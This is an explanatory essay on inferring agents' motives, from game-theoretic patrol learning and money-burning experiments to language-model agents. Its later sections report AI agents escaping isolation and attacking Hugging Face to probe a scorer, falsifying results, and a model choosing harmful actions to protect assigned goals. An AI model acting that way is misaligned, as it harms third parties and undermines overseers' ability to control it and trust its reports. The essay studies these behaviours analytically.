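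The proof that watching can fail uses a small example, which can be set in a kitchen. The owner decides how often a colleague works at the pot and at the counter, and a cook then chooses where to stand. A hostile cook gets a reward of 0.75 for being at the same station as her colleague and 0.25 for being at the other one. For a considerate cook, these rewards are reversed. If the rota splits the colleague's time equally, both cooks expect 0.5 at either station, so each has no preference and stands at the pot half the time. An observer therefore couldn't tell them apart on this rota, however many shifts they watched.

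The difference matters if the owner wants the cook at the pot. With β = 1, if the owner always sends the colleague to the pot, the hostile cook goes there 62% of the time and the considerate cook 38%. If the owner always sends the colleague to the counter, these percentages are reversed. An owner who had seen only the equal split would have to guess where to send the colleague, but could find out by changing the rota. If the colleague works at the pot 80% of the time, the hostile cook goes there 57% of the time and the considerate cook 43%.

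For any single policy the leader might use, not just the equal split, Bergerault and colleagues construct two followers who respond to it identically, even though the leader should then use a different policy for each. No method that uses only those responses, however many there are, can guarantee a probability above one half of keeping the leader's loss below a certain amount. At β = 1 that amount is about 0.08, on a scale where the leader's payoff runs from 0 to 1.

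### Choosing the most informative policy

Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm treats the follower's reward as a weighted sum of d known features and looks for the weights. It works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader plays a planned mix of actions that covers all the features.
2. The algorithm finds the weights that make the follower's responses so far most likely.
3. Using those weights, it calculates how much each possible policy would add to what it already knows.
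4. The leader commits to the most informative policy, the algorithm records one response, and the process returns to step 2.

Step 3 uses a measure called Fisher information. For a policy μ, it is

I(μ) = β² × Cov(features of the follower's response, averaged over μ)

A policy is informative if the follower might plausibly respond in several ways and those responses differ in their features. If G is the total information so far, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest trace(G⁻¹ × I(μ)). Multiplying by G⁻¹ favours information about weights that are still uncertain. In the kitchen example, the only unknown is how much the cook wants to be near her colleague. The equal split provides no information about this, the 80% rota provides 0.022 per shift, and always sending him to the same station provides 0.059, so the algorithm would choose a rota that always sends him to the same station.

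Choosing policies this way helps most when few of them are informative. The researchers tested a game in which only one of the leader's many actions affected the follower's reward. That action earned the leader 0.88 on average, because the follower responded favourably 88% of the time. Any other action earned 0.75. A leader who thought the follower was indifferent would expect only 0.5 from the informative action, and so would never take it. The algorithm quickly found the informative action. Two versions that chose policies at random learned much more slowly and fell further behind as the number of actions grew.

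After the warm-up and K further interactions, the leader's loss is, with high probability, at most of order d/√K, where d is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes about four times as many interactions. Doubling the number of features doubles the bound, so an observer who describes the agent in more detail needs more interactions to reach the same bound. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest games, no algorithm can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K. That lower limit grows with √d rather than d, so a better algorithm might need fewer interactions when there are many features.

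### Poachers in a simulated park

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The simulation, from the GUARD benchmark, uses recorded elephant movements and divides the park into a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers first choose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher then picks a location. His reward has three features: the share of the location that the patrol covers, the value of the animals there, and the product of the two. The true weights were 0, 1 and −2/3, so fully patrolling a location cut its value to him by two thirds. His β was about 2.2.

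Bergerault and colleagues compared their algorithm with five others over 50 runs. Two of these chose patrols at random, one only once and the other afresh each time. The other three observed the poacher responding to rangers who had already worked out an optimal or equilibrium policy. This gave them a considerable advantage, because real rangers would need to know the poacher's rewards to work out such a policy. They report that their algorithm matched or beat all five at the original task of protecting animals, although the best passive method came close. Its advantage was clearer when they gave the rangers ten new objectives, such as prioritising particular areas, and reused the inferred rewards without any further observation.

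The close result on the original task is unsurprising because the poacher has 23 locations to choose from. A single patrol policy therefore gives the observer 22 comparisons, which will usually be enough to determine three weights. The kitchen example gives only one comparison for a reward function with four unknown entries. Active testing should therefore matter more when an agent has few options or the observer knows little about what it might want.

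The error bound doesn't really cover this experiment, because it requires a warm-up that grows exponentially with β and the size of the weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 98,000 interactions for the simulated park. The researchers used a warm-up of 50 or none at all, and found the choice made little difference. This is encouraging for practical use, but the evidence comes from simulations in which the poacher's rewards had exactly the assumed form.

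The weight of 0 on coverage also means that the poacher avoids rangers only because they reduce his catch. A poacher who wanted to attack rangers would have a positive weight on coverage and would go where the patrols are, even if there were few animals there. If rangers always patrolled the richest areas, they would find it hard to tell whether a poacher was following them or the elephants, but they could find out by moving the patrols.

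### Do the choices fit any aim at all?

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower tends to choose what is best for him. Economists have a test of whether an agent pursues a consistent aim at all. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) adapts this test to identify the strategies of radars and other machines. The observer varies the prices of several things and checks whether all the agent's choices could be explained by some utility function, which ranks the possible combinations by giving each a number.

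Suppose a cook has ten spare minutes each shift, which she can spend garnishing her own plates or delaying her colleague. On Monday, a garnish takes one minute and a delay takes two, and she garnishes two plates and delays him four times. On Tuesday, a garnish takes two minutes and a delay takes one, and she garnishes four plates and delays him twice. On each day, the other day's combination would have taken only eight minutes. Her choice on Monday therefore suggests that she prefers Monday's combination, while her choice on Tuesday suggests the opposite. No utility function that rises with both activities fits her choices on both days.

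For longer records, the observer can use a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. On occasion k, let pₖ be the list of prices and qₖ the list of quantities that the agent chose. A utility function that rises with every quantity can explain all the choices if and only if there are numbers uₖ and mₖ, with every mₖ above zero, such that

uₛ ≤ uₖ + mₖ × pₖ · (qₛ − qₖ)

for every pair of occasions k and s. Here uₖ is the utility of what the agent chose on occasion k, and mₖ is how much a little more budget would have been worth to it then. The last term, pₖ · (qₛ − qₖ), is how much more the other choice would have cost at that day's prices. In words, a choice the agent made on another day can be better than today's only by as much as the extra spending would have been worth. For the cook, the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2m₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(m₁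 + m₂), which is impossible.

With N occasions, there are about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, and a computer can quickly check whether they have a solution. If they do, the observer can construct utility functions that fit the agent's observed choices and use them to predict its response to new prices.

Passing the test can be weak evidence when there are few observations. If the cook split her ten minutes at random each day, she would still pass this two-day test 89% of the time. If every price doubled from Monday to Tuesday, she would pass whatever she did. The observer therefore needs many occasions on which the relative prices differ.

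Passing also doesn't show that the cook enjoys delaying her colleague, because the theorem assumes that she wants more of everything she spends time on. If delaying him also gets her dish to the front of the queue, the same utility function describes a selfish cook. A hostile person who makes a few careless choices will fail, so failing doesn't rule out hostility either.

Krishnamurthy describes ways to handle choices that narrowly fail the consistency test. One is to report the largest share of occasions that are consistent with one another, which is one half for the cook's two days. Another, for choices measured with error, is to find the smallest allowance that would make the inequalities solvable and compare it with what measurement error alone could produce. The observer can limit the risk of wrongly rejecting a consistent agent to, say, 5%, then choose prices that make inconsistent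 agents easier to detect.

### Malicious agents in a sensor field

Krishnamurthy suggests using a multi-agent version of the test to identify malicious cooperation. The agents move around a field of sensors. The observer records how far each agent stays from each sensor and varies how hard it is to move away. Malicious agents prefer to avoid detection, and each one's preferred distance depends on where the others are. Harmless agents have no preference about position, so they move at random.

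The inequalities now contain one shared number uₖ for each occasion and a separate mₖⁱ for each agent i:

uₛ ≤ uₖ + Σ mₖⁱ × pₖ · (qₛⁱ − qₖⁱ)

The sum runs over the agents. If the inequalities have a solution, the record is consistent with a Nash equilibrium of a game in which a single function tracks every agent's incentive to change position. Krishnamurthy restricts the test to these games because almost any record might pass a test that allowed games in general.

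Krishnamurthy gives no results for this example, and the test's link to malice is weak. The test separates agents with a consistent joint pattern from agents who move at random. It identifies malice only because the example assumes that all harmless agents move at random. It could flag a group of birdwatchers who keep away from humming equipment and stay within sight of one another, and it might miss two saboteurs who get in each other's way.

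*Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) uses similar inequalities to test whether drones that respond to radar signals are coordinating. The drones count as coordinating if they act as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their individual utilities. In an example with three drones over ten time steps, the responses pass the test. The paper claims only to detect coordination, which doesn't show that the drones are harmful, since a fleet delivering parcels would coordinate too.

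### Paying to destroy other people's money

An observer can rule out ordinary self-interest by making sure that an agent gains nothing from causing harm. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, did this with groups of four people who sat behind screens and decided anonymously. The participants first built up money over ten rounds of betting. In each round, two of them received 130 units to bet with and the other two received 100. The favoured pair also got a gift of 500 units. Everybody knew of these advantages, which depended only on the alphabetical order of surnames. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average, and the others with about £6.

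Each participant could then destroy the others' money. Destroying one unit cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 units, depending on the session. Nobody could gain money this way, and everyone decided only once, so nobody could benefit from a reputation for toughness. In the main sessions, 62.5% of participants paid to destroy money, and the average participant lost 48.7% of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 0.25 to stop most of this. That price did reduce the amount people destroyed, but prices up to 0.10 made almost no difference.

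The price a person pays puts an upper limit on their altruism level, λ. Someone who weighs only the two payoffs and pays 0.25 to destroy 1 must have a λ of −0.25 or lower, while someone who pays 0.02 may have a λ as high as −0.02. An observer could measure a person's λ quite directly by raising the price until the person stopped paying.

Some participants may have misunderstood the rules. Zizzo and Oswald gave an extra spoken explanation in about half the sessions, and looked separately at people who seemed to have understood. Among these, 67% destroyed money without the extra explanation and 58% with it, so confusion can account for only a small part of the result. The researchers also raised negative balances to zero, so anyone who expected to lose everything could destroy money for free. But negative balances were about equally common among participants who destroyed money and those who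 didn't.

### Envy, fairness or spite?

People can have motives other than hostility even when they can't profit from destroying someone's money. Zizzo and Oswald's participants mostly destroyed at least as much of the richest player's money as of anyone else's. Those who hadn't received gifts also cared whether another player had won money by betting or been given it. A single λ can't represent this, because it would give every player's money the same weight. Zizzo's *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory* (2000) reports three related experiments in which 80% of the people who destroyed or redistributed money similarly reduced richer players' money more.

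Someone who pays to lower another person's income may be acting from envy or from a belief in equality. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports a game in which people paid to lower some incomes and to raise others, and inequality strongly influenced both choices. Spite can't explain why someone would pay to raise a stranger's income. An observer who only gives people the chance to destroy money won't see whether they would also pay to raise incomes, and may mistake a believer in equality for a hostile person.

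In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove inequality as a motive for harming someone. They put 40 students at Tilburg University into fixed, anonymous pairs. In each round, the students earned money by filling in questionnaires about magazine advertisements, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. Each could then destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's money at no cost. In one version, the partner could see exactly what had happened. In the other, the partner also lost a random amount, which usually made it impossible to tell what had caused the loss.

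Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when their partner could see it and in 39.4% when they could hide it. Envy doesn't explain the hidden destruction well. Students destroyed the most in secret, about 22 cents, in rounds when they had earned as much as they could expect their partner to have, and about 14 cents when they had earned less, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The questionnaires gave the students something else to do, which should have reduced both boredom and the feeling that the researchers wanted them to destroy money. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people take pleasure in being nasty, but accept that some may have destroyed money because they expected their partner to do the same.

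Another problem with this conclusion is that destroying money was free. A perfectly selfish student therefore had no reason to prefer any of the nine possible amounts, from 0 to 80 cents, and under the softmax choice rule would destroy something in eight decisions out of nine, or 89%. The 39.4% is less than half of that, so it isn't evidence of a negative λ by itself. It could come from students who didn't care what happened to their partner and sometimes pressed the button for no particular reason. Even a small price would have stopped a consistent selfish student, but a determined hostile one would still have been willing to pay.

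In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), two players had the same amount of money and decided once whether to pay to reduce the other's. People paid more often in a version where the other player might lose the money anyway, even though paying then caused less harm on average. People who cared only about the other player's loss should have been less willing to pay in that version. Abbink and Herrmann's explanation is that the chance of an accidental loss makes nastiness feel less wrong. If so, an observer who ignores how wrong the act feels will infer different levels of altruism for the same person depending on how responsible that person feels.

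### Costs, bystanders and agents who notice

Experimenting on an agent can allow harm in the meantime. Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm chooses patrols for what they reveal, and its error bound applies only to the policy the rangers adopt at the end, not to the animals poachers kill while the rangers are learning. A real park would have to weigh those losses against better protection later, and might prefer a slightly less informative patrol that leaves fewer elephants exposed.

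The test may also harm somebody who never agreed to it. To find out whether a cook is keener to block a partner who has more to lose, the owner must pair her with such a partner, and a hostile cook will make him lose it. Zizzo and Oswald's participants risked only money from the experiment, and everyone was guaranteed £3. The owner could similarly promise to make up the partner's losses. But if the cook found out, she would know that blocking no longer hurt him, and the owner could learn nothing about hostility from her behaviour.

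Agents who recognise a test can change their behaviour. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, people destroyed much less when their partner could see it, and destruction rose sharply in the final round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. A hostile cook who realises that the owner is watching might wait until the trial week is over. Krishnamurthy shows how a machine that knows about the revealed-preference test can adjust its choices so that they only just satisfy the test's inequalities. This makes its utility harder to identify, though the machine performs slightly worse.

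The owner can make a test harder to recognise by using changes that happen in any kitchen, such as a new rota or a broken pot. But the owner then has less control over what varies, and the cook may respond to something else that changed at the same time. If the pot breaks on the busiest night of the year, she may get in her colleague's way because there is nowhere else to stand.

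## Can language-model agents be classified by their motives?

An observer can classify language-model agents by motive only to a limited extent. Their inferred preferences predict what they will do in situations much like those already observed, but changing the format of a dilemma can make them cause harm many times more or less often. These agents also write out their reasoning, which can show what they believed if the observer has grounds to trust it.

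A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly picking the next token, a word or part of a word. It becomes an agent when software treats some of that text as commands, such as to send an email or run code.

### What changes when the agent is a language model

For every possible next token v, the model calculates a number called a logit, z(v). It then picks v with probability proportional to exp(z(v)/τ), where τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. This is the softmax choice rule with β = 1/τ. Someone with access to the model's logits knows β exactly and can calculate the odds of each next token from a single prompt, whereas someone observing a cook has to watch many shifts to estimate her odds of blocking the pot and can only guess her β.

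However, this β only describes how the agent picks tokens, not how consistently it pursues an aim over hundreds of steps. Many sentences can describe the same action, so the observer also has to group them before calculating how likely the action is.

Wording is a bigger problem. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) notes that these agents' social behaviour can depend heavily on how a situation is framed, the prompt wording, the model family and what happened earlier in the interaction, and suggests that such behaviour isn't a fixed property of the model alone. An observer could still write down a single reward function by treating the prompt as part of the situation s. But if every new wording counts as a new situation, the observer can't use that function to predict behaviour under wordings they haven't tried.

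*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) distinguishes a model's inherent preferences from those a prompt induces, for example by telling it to act as a baby who loves candy. The inherent preferences can affect how closely the model follows the prompt. An observer therefore has to decide whether to classify the model itself or the model in a particular role.

### Inferring rewards from text

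Several researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tries to reconstruct the goals that developers trained into a model. One method it describes uses a wide-margin rule like Ng and Russell's. The paper acknowledges that other reward functions may fit the same behaviour.

Developers can compare a language model's inferred rewards with what they rewarded during training, a check that isn't available for a driver or a Twitter troll. But the model may have learned to pursue something else, so a mismatch could mean that either the inference or the training went wrong.

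*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps a range of possible reward functions and tracks how much the range narrows as evidence accumulates. It then checks the inferred rewards by using them to train a model. The paper presents this as a way to verify what a language model is "actually optimizing". That claim seems too strong, because a reward function can reproduce behaviour without being the one that produced it, as in the game of Chicken.

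*IR$^3$* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in how its success is measured. This is narrower than identifying a model's motives in general, and probably easier, because the observer knows which measure the model might be exploiting.

### Weighing a goal against a harm

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies cases where a model can protect a goal only by causing harm. Jaipersaud and Creager wrote 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harms, from delaying non-urgent help to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing every goal with every harm gives 252 conflicts. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

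In the simplest format, the model reads a few lines and answers with one letter, for either the harmful action or refusal. The researchers take the difference between the two letters' logits:

d = z(harmful action) − z(refusal)

At τ = 1, the probability of choosing harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so d is the log-odds of choosing harm, just as the cook has log-odds of blocking. The value of d was averaged over five phrasings of the question and both orders of the answers, because the order can affect which answer letter the model chooses.

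They then measured the goals and harms separately. The model compared pairs of goals, judging which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms, judging which would be worse to commit. From these answers, the researchers gave each goal a number u for its importance, such that

probability of judging the loss of goal i worse than that of goal j = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

A difference of 2 means the model would judge losing goal i worse 88% of the time. The researchers built a severity scale for the harms in the same way. The fitted order matched the model's preferred answer for 99% of pairs of goals and 98% of pairs of harms. Leaving out one phrasing hardly changed the rankings. On these questions, at least, the model behaves as if it has consistent preferences.

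Next, they tested whether the two scales could predict the conflicts:

d ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

The constants a, b and c are the same for every conflict. This formula explained 56% of the variation in d among conflicts not used to fit it, compared with 23% using only the goals and 30% using only the harms. It did almost as well on goals and harms that appeared in none of the conflicts used to fit it.

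Giving every goal and harm its own effect, instead of relying on the two scales, raised the figure to 81%. The effects of goals and harms therefore mostly add up, but the model's judgement of how bad it would be to lose a goal doesn't fully predict what it will do to protect that goal. Adding an adjustment for each type of harm barely helped, so there is little sign that the model treats any type, such as deception or coercion, as forbidden regardless of the stakes.

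These results don't suggest hostility, because the model was less willing to act as the harm became more severe. The model's choices can still count as evidence of a harmful motive, because harm in these conflicts is a means to an end. A severity score isn't the same as a victim's loss, so c doesn't measure the model's level of altruism.

A detector also shouldn't treat every harmful choice alike. In one of the 252 conflicts, a model can save a hundred people by sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider. Most people would probably worry more about a model that refused than about one that sent the schedule.

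### From an answer to an action

A model may choose an answer and then do something else. To check for this, Jaipersaud and Creager asked the model to answer and then call one of two tools, one to carry out the harm and one to decline. They also inserted each answer into the conversation themselves to see what the model did after answers it would rarely have given.

After an inserted harmful answer, the model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After an inserted refusal, it did so in 71 of 2,520. If w is the probability of the harmful answer, the probability of the harmful action is approximately

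0.034 + 0.947 × w

When the model answered for itself as well, it almost always took the harmful action in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost never took it in 62.

This is strong evidence that the model acts consistently with an answer already in the conversation, even one that someone else wrote. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting motive, because the same model will carry out either choice. Jaipersaud and Creager don't claim that the result extends to agents with more freedom.

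### The same conflict in different formats

The researchers then put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios. For one-letter answers, the scenario changed the log-odds roughly as follows:

d in the scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 × d in the short prompt

If d is 5 in the short prompt, the model chooses harm 99% of the time. In the scenario, d falls to about −2 and the probability to 12%. An observer who inferred the model's preferences from short prompts would greatly overestimate how often it chooses harm in the scenarios. The order of the conflicts changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so short prompts still roughly indicate which conflicts are riskiest.

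The response format also affected how often the model chose harm. The table shows the rate for each of six formats, all using the same 94 conflicts.

| Format | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Scenario, answer with one letter | 37.5% |
| Scenario, describe the next step in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Scenario, call one of five tools | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the harmful action stated as the only way to save the goal | 45.3% |
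| Mailbox, with the relevant messages open but no such statement | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, with the messages still to be found | 2.8% |

The percentage in the first row comes from the logits. For the other rows, another language model classified each response as harmful, a refusal or neither. The mailbox formats give the agent several turns and a set of tools. The last of these formats most resembles the tests in which other researchers have found models blackmailing executives.

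The 2.8% looks reassuring, but Jaipersaud and Creager split it into two factors:

rate of harmful action = share of runs that resolve the conflict × share of those that are harmful

In 84% of runs where the model had to find the messages itself, it neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Roughly 18% of the remaining runs were harmful, or 2.8% of the total. Reading that low rate as reluctance would confuse preference with ability, a version of the problem of separating reward from rationality. A more capable model with the same preferences might find the messages more often and cause more harm. The exact rate is also uncertain, because an author who checked 30 of these runs agreed with the judging model on only 25.

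The study covers only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and other models may respond differently to stories and tools. But its appendix cites related problems in other studies. For example, Zhou and Ackerman found that preferences inferred from forced choices didn't act as incentives when models did realistic writing tasks.

### Measuring a model's regard for others

Games with known payoffs are a natural place to measure how much a model cares about others. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) studies the strategies and biases of language-model agents. But recognising an agent's strategy isn't enough to infer how altruistic it is.

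An observer could vary the payoffs, as the owner did by charging a fee for blocking the pot. Suppose a model's log-odds of taking an action fall by 0.8 when the action takes one more point from the model, and by 0.4 when it takes one more point from another player. The model's λ is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The observer can repeat the test in fresh conversations, so that earlier rounds won't affect the model's choices, and can read the log-odds without waiting for hundreds of choices.

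If a fictional scenario changes the log-odds in the way Jaipersaud and Creager found, this estimate should stay the same. Subtracting 7.53 from every value of d doesn't change the differences between them, and multiplying by 1.10 scales both differences equally, so λ remains 0.5. But their line describes an average over conflicts between goals and harms, and it would need to be tested on games before being applied to them.

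The points are also only numbers in a prompt. When a student destroys a partner's earnings, the partner loses real money, but a language model neither gains nor loses anything when its score changes. The model may just be writing what a player in such a game would do.

Assigned roles make this harder. In games such as Werewolf and Avalon, some players have hidden identities and may need to mislead the others to win. A model that lies in such a role is following the rules, so an observer who concluded from its lies that it had little regard for others would mostly be measuring the role. To learn about the model itself, the observer would need to see it in several roles, including some in which it gains nothing by lying.

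### Why agents joined the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main evidence on the agents' motives comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written.

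OpenAI had given the agents computer-security tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer (the program that marks the tasks) worked, rather than to steal answers.

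To reach this judgement, METR had other language-model agents read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysing agents labelled every reason they found in each record, so a single record could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting the scorer's code, or information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
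| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program of their task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysing agents had to pick a main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other records for about 30. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something worth sharing.

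METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change with an innocent description. METR couldn't rule out that the model had been deliberately misleading.

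The labels also cover only agents that joined the attack. To find out whether an interest in the scorer led agents to join, we would need to know how common that interest was among agents that didn't. Many agents had been trying to deceive the scorer for days before the attack began, so the 97 may reflect what everyone on the message board wanted more than why these agents joined.

The conclusion about the scorer is therefore plausible, but the individual counts are weak evidence.

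### Is written reasoning reliable evidence?

The agents' reasoning revealed a false belief that an observer couldn't easily have inferred from their actions. They had worked out how to produce correct answers to their tasks, but they didn't rely on this method because they believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and METR thinks the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the answers.

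Someone who knew how the scorer really worked, but hadn't read the agents' reasoning, would have seen them attack a company for information they didn't need. That person would naturally infer that the agents valued the attack for its own sake. Their reasoning suggests instead that they mistakenly thought they needed the information.

The reasoning also shows that agents often knew their behaviour was outside their instructions. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another went ahead, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent decided not to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, though it kept investigating. An agent that wanted to damage the company would have had little reason to hold back, but a single case can't show what the others wanted.

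Agents that expect someone to read their reasoning may leave things out, but the agents METR studied generally seemed unconcerned about being read. They worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning. At least 96 of the records METR studied contained falsified results, although all the cases it found were small tests. Because the agents tampered with the record of their actions, that record may not be better evidence than their words, though we might normally expect it to be.

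METR suggests that OpenAI's policy of trying not to train on written reasoning may explain this lack of concern. If so, the reasoning is useful partly because nobody rewarded or punished the agents for it. A developer who trained agents to stop writing about cheating might just teach them to cheat without mentioning it.

Honest reasoning can still be incomplete. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans, but it said its searches could have missed stronger ones. Much of the agents' reasoning was also hard to understand without context. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim extracts, so readers have to rely on METR's paraphrases for the rest.

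### What reward inference could have added

The altruism model would probably have made the agents look kind if applied to their messages to one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments for the group. But the victim, Hugging Face, wasn't part of those exchanges, so the model would have left out how the agents treated it. The same gap made abusive Reddit users look friendly when they agreed with each other.

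The agents that volunteered for risky experiments may not have been acting out of kindness. Some thought they were already certain to fail, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that gives up almost nothing to help others may have a very small λ. Other volunteers may have been following orders, since agents assigned work to one another, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

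Sorting individual agents by motive would have added little, because over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. About 95% of the participants were also copies of a single model. The more useful comparison is with the rest of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, so differences in their situations may explain more than differences in their preferences.

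Reward inference would have been most useful for designing an experiment. OpenAI could run new copies in a sealed simulation, give them impossible tasks and tell them truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer. Agents that attacked only to learn about the scorer should mostly stop. If they kept attacking, the broader interest in infrastructure and credentials would look more important as a motive. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

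### Is it useful to say that these agents have rewards?

Immorlica and colleagues argue that training gives an AI system objectives and constraints, so it acts as though it were maximising implicit preferences. They accept that comparing such systems to people can be misleading, but their argument rests only on the systems appearing to use common-sense reasoning. In their model, an AI consultant's payoff depends on its conversation with the user and on facts about the world, but not on what happens after the user acts.

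Immorlica and colleagues use this model to show how a well-meaning system can fail its user. If developers reward a chatbot for advice that seems helpful at the time, it may overemphasise a product's surprising features, because pointing them out makes the advice seem more useful. In one of their examples, a rational user gains nothing from such advice, even though all of it is accurate. An observer could find this problem by inferring what the chatbot was maximising, but not by looking only for hostility.

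The argument against talking about motives is that it suggests these agents are more stable than they are. If a cook sabotages her colleague, we expect her to be a risk in another kitchen too. But Qwen chose harm in 73.8% of responses in one format and 2.8% in another, even though it faced the same conflicts in both. Neither figure alone is grounds for calling it ruthless or harmless, because the format affected how often it chose harm.

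One of the investigators wrote about the Hugging Face attack on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of a reposted version suggested a simpler motive for it, which is that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. This explanation fits most agents' interest in the scorer. It doesn't fit the agents that risked their own tasks for others quite as well, unless they had already given up on succeeding. It is also a claim about what the agents were trying to do, so it requires the same kind of evidence as METR's.

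The two positions make different predictions. If a reward function is a useful summary of an agent, one inferred in one format should predict behaviour in another. Qwen's preferences in short prompts roughly predicted which conflicts would be riskiest in a scenario, but they predicted poorly how often harm would occur. Inferred rewards therefore seem useful for choosing which situations to test, but to measure the rate of harm, a developer has to test the agent in the format people will use.

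Flagging one copy of a model while trusting the next also makes little sense. If most copies look for a way to cheat when given an impossible task, the flag should apply to the model in that situation, and the developer can change either the model or the situation.
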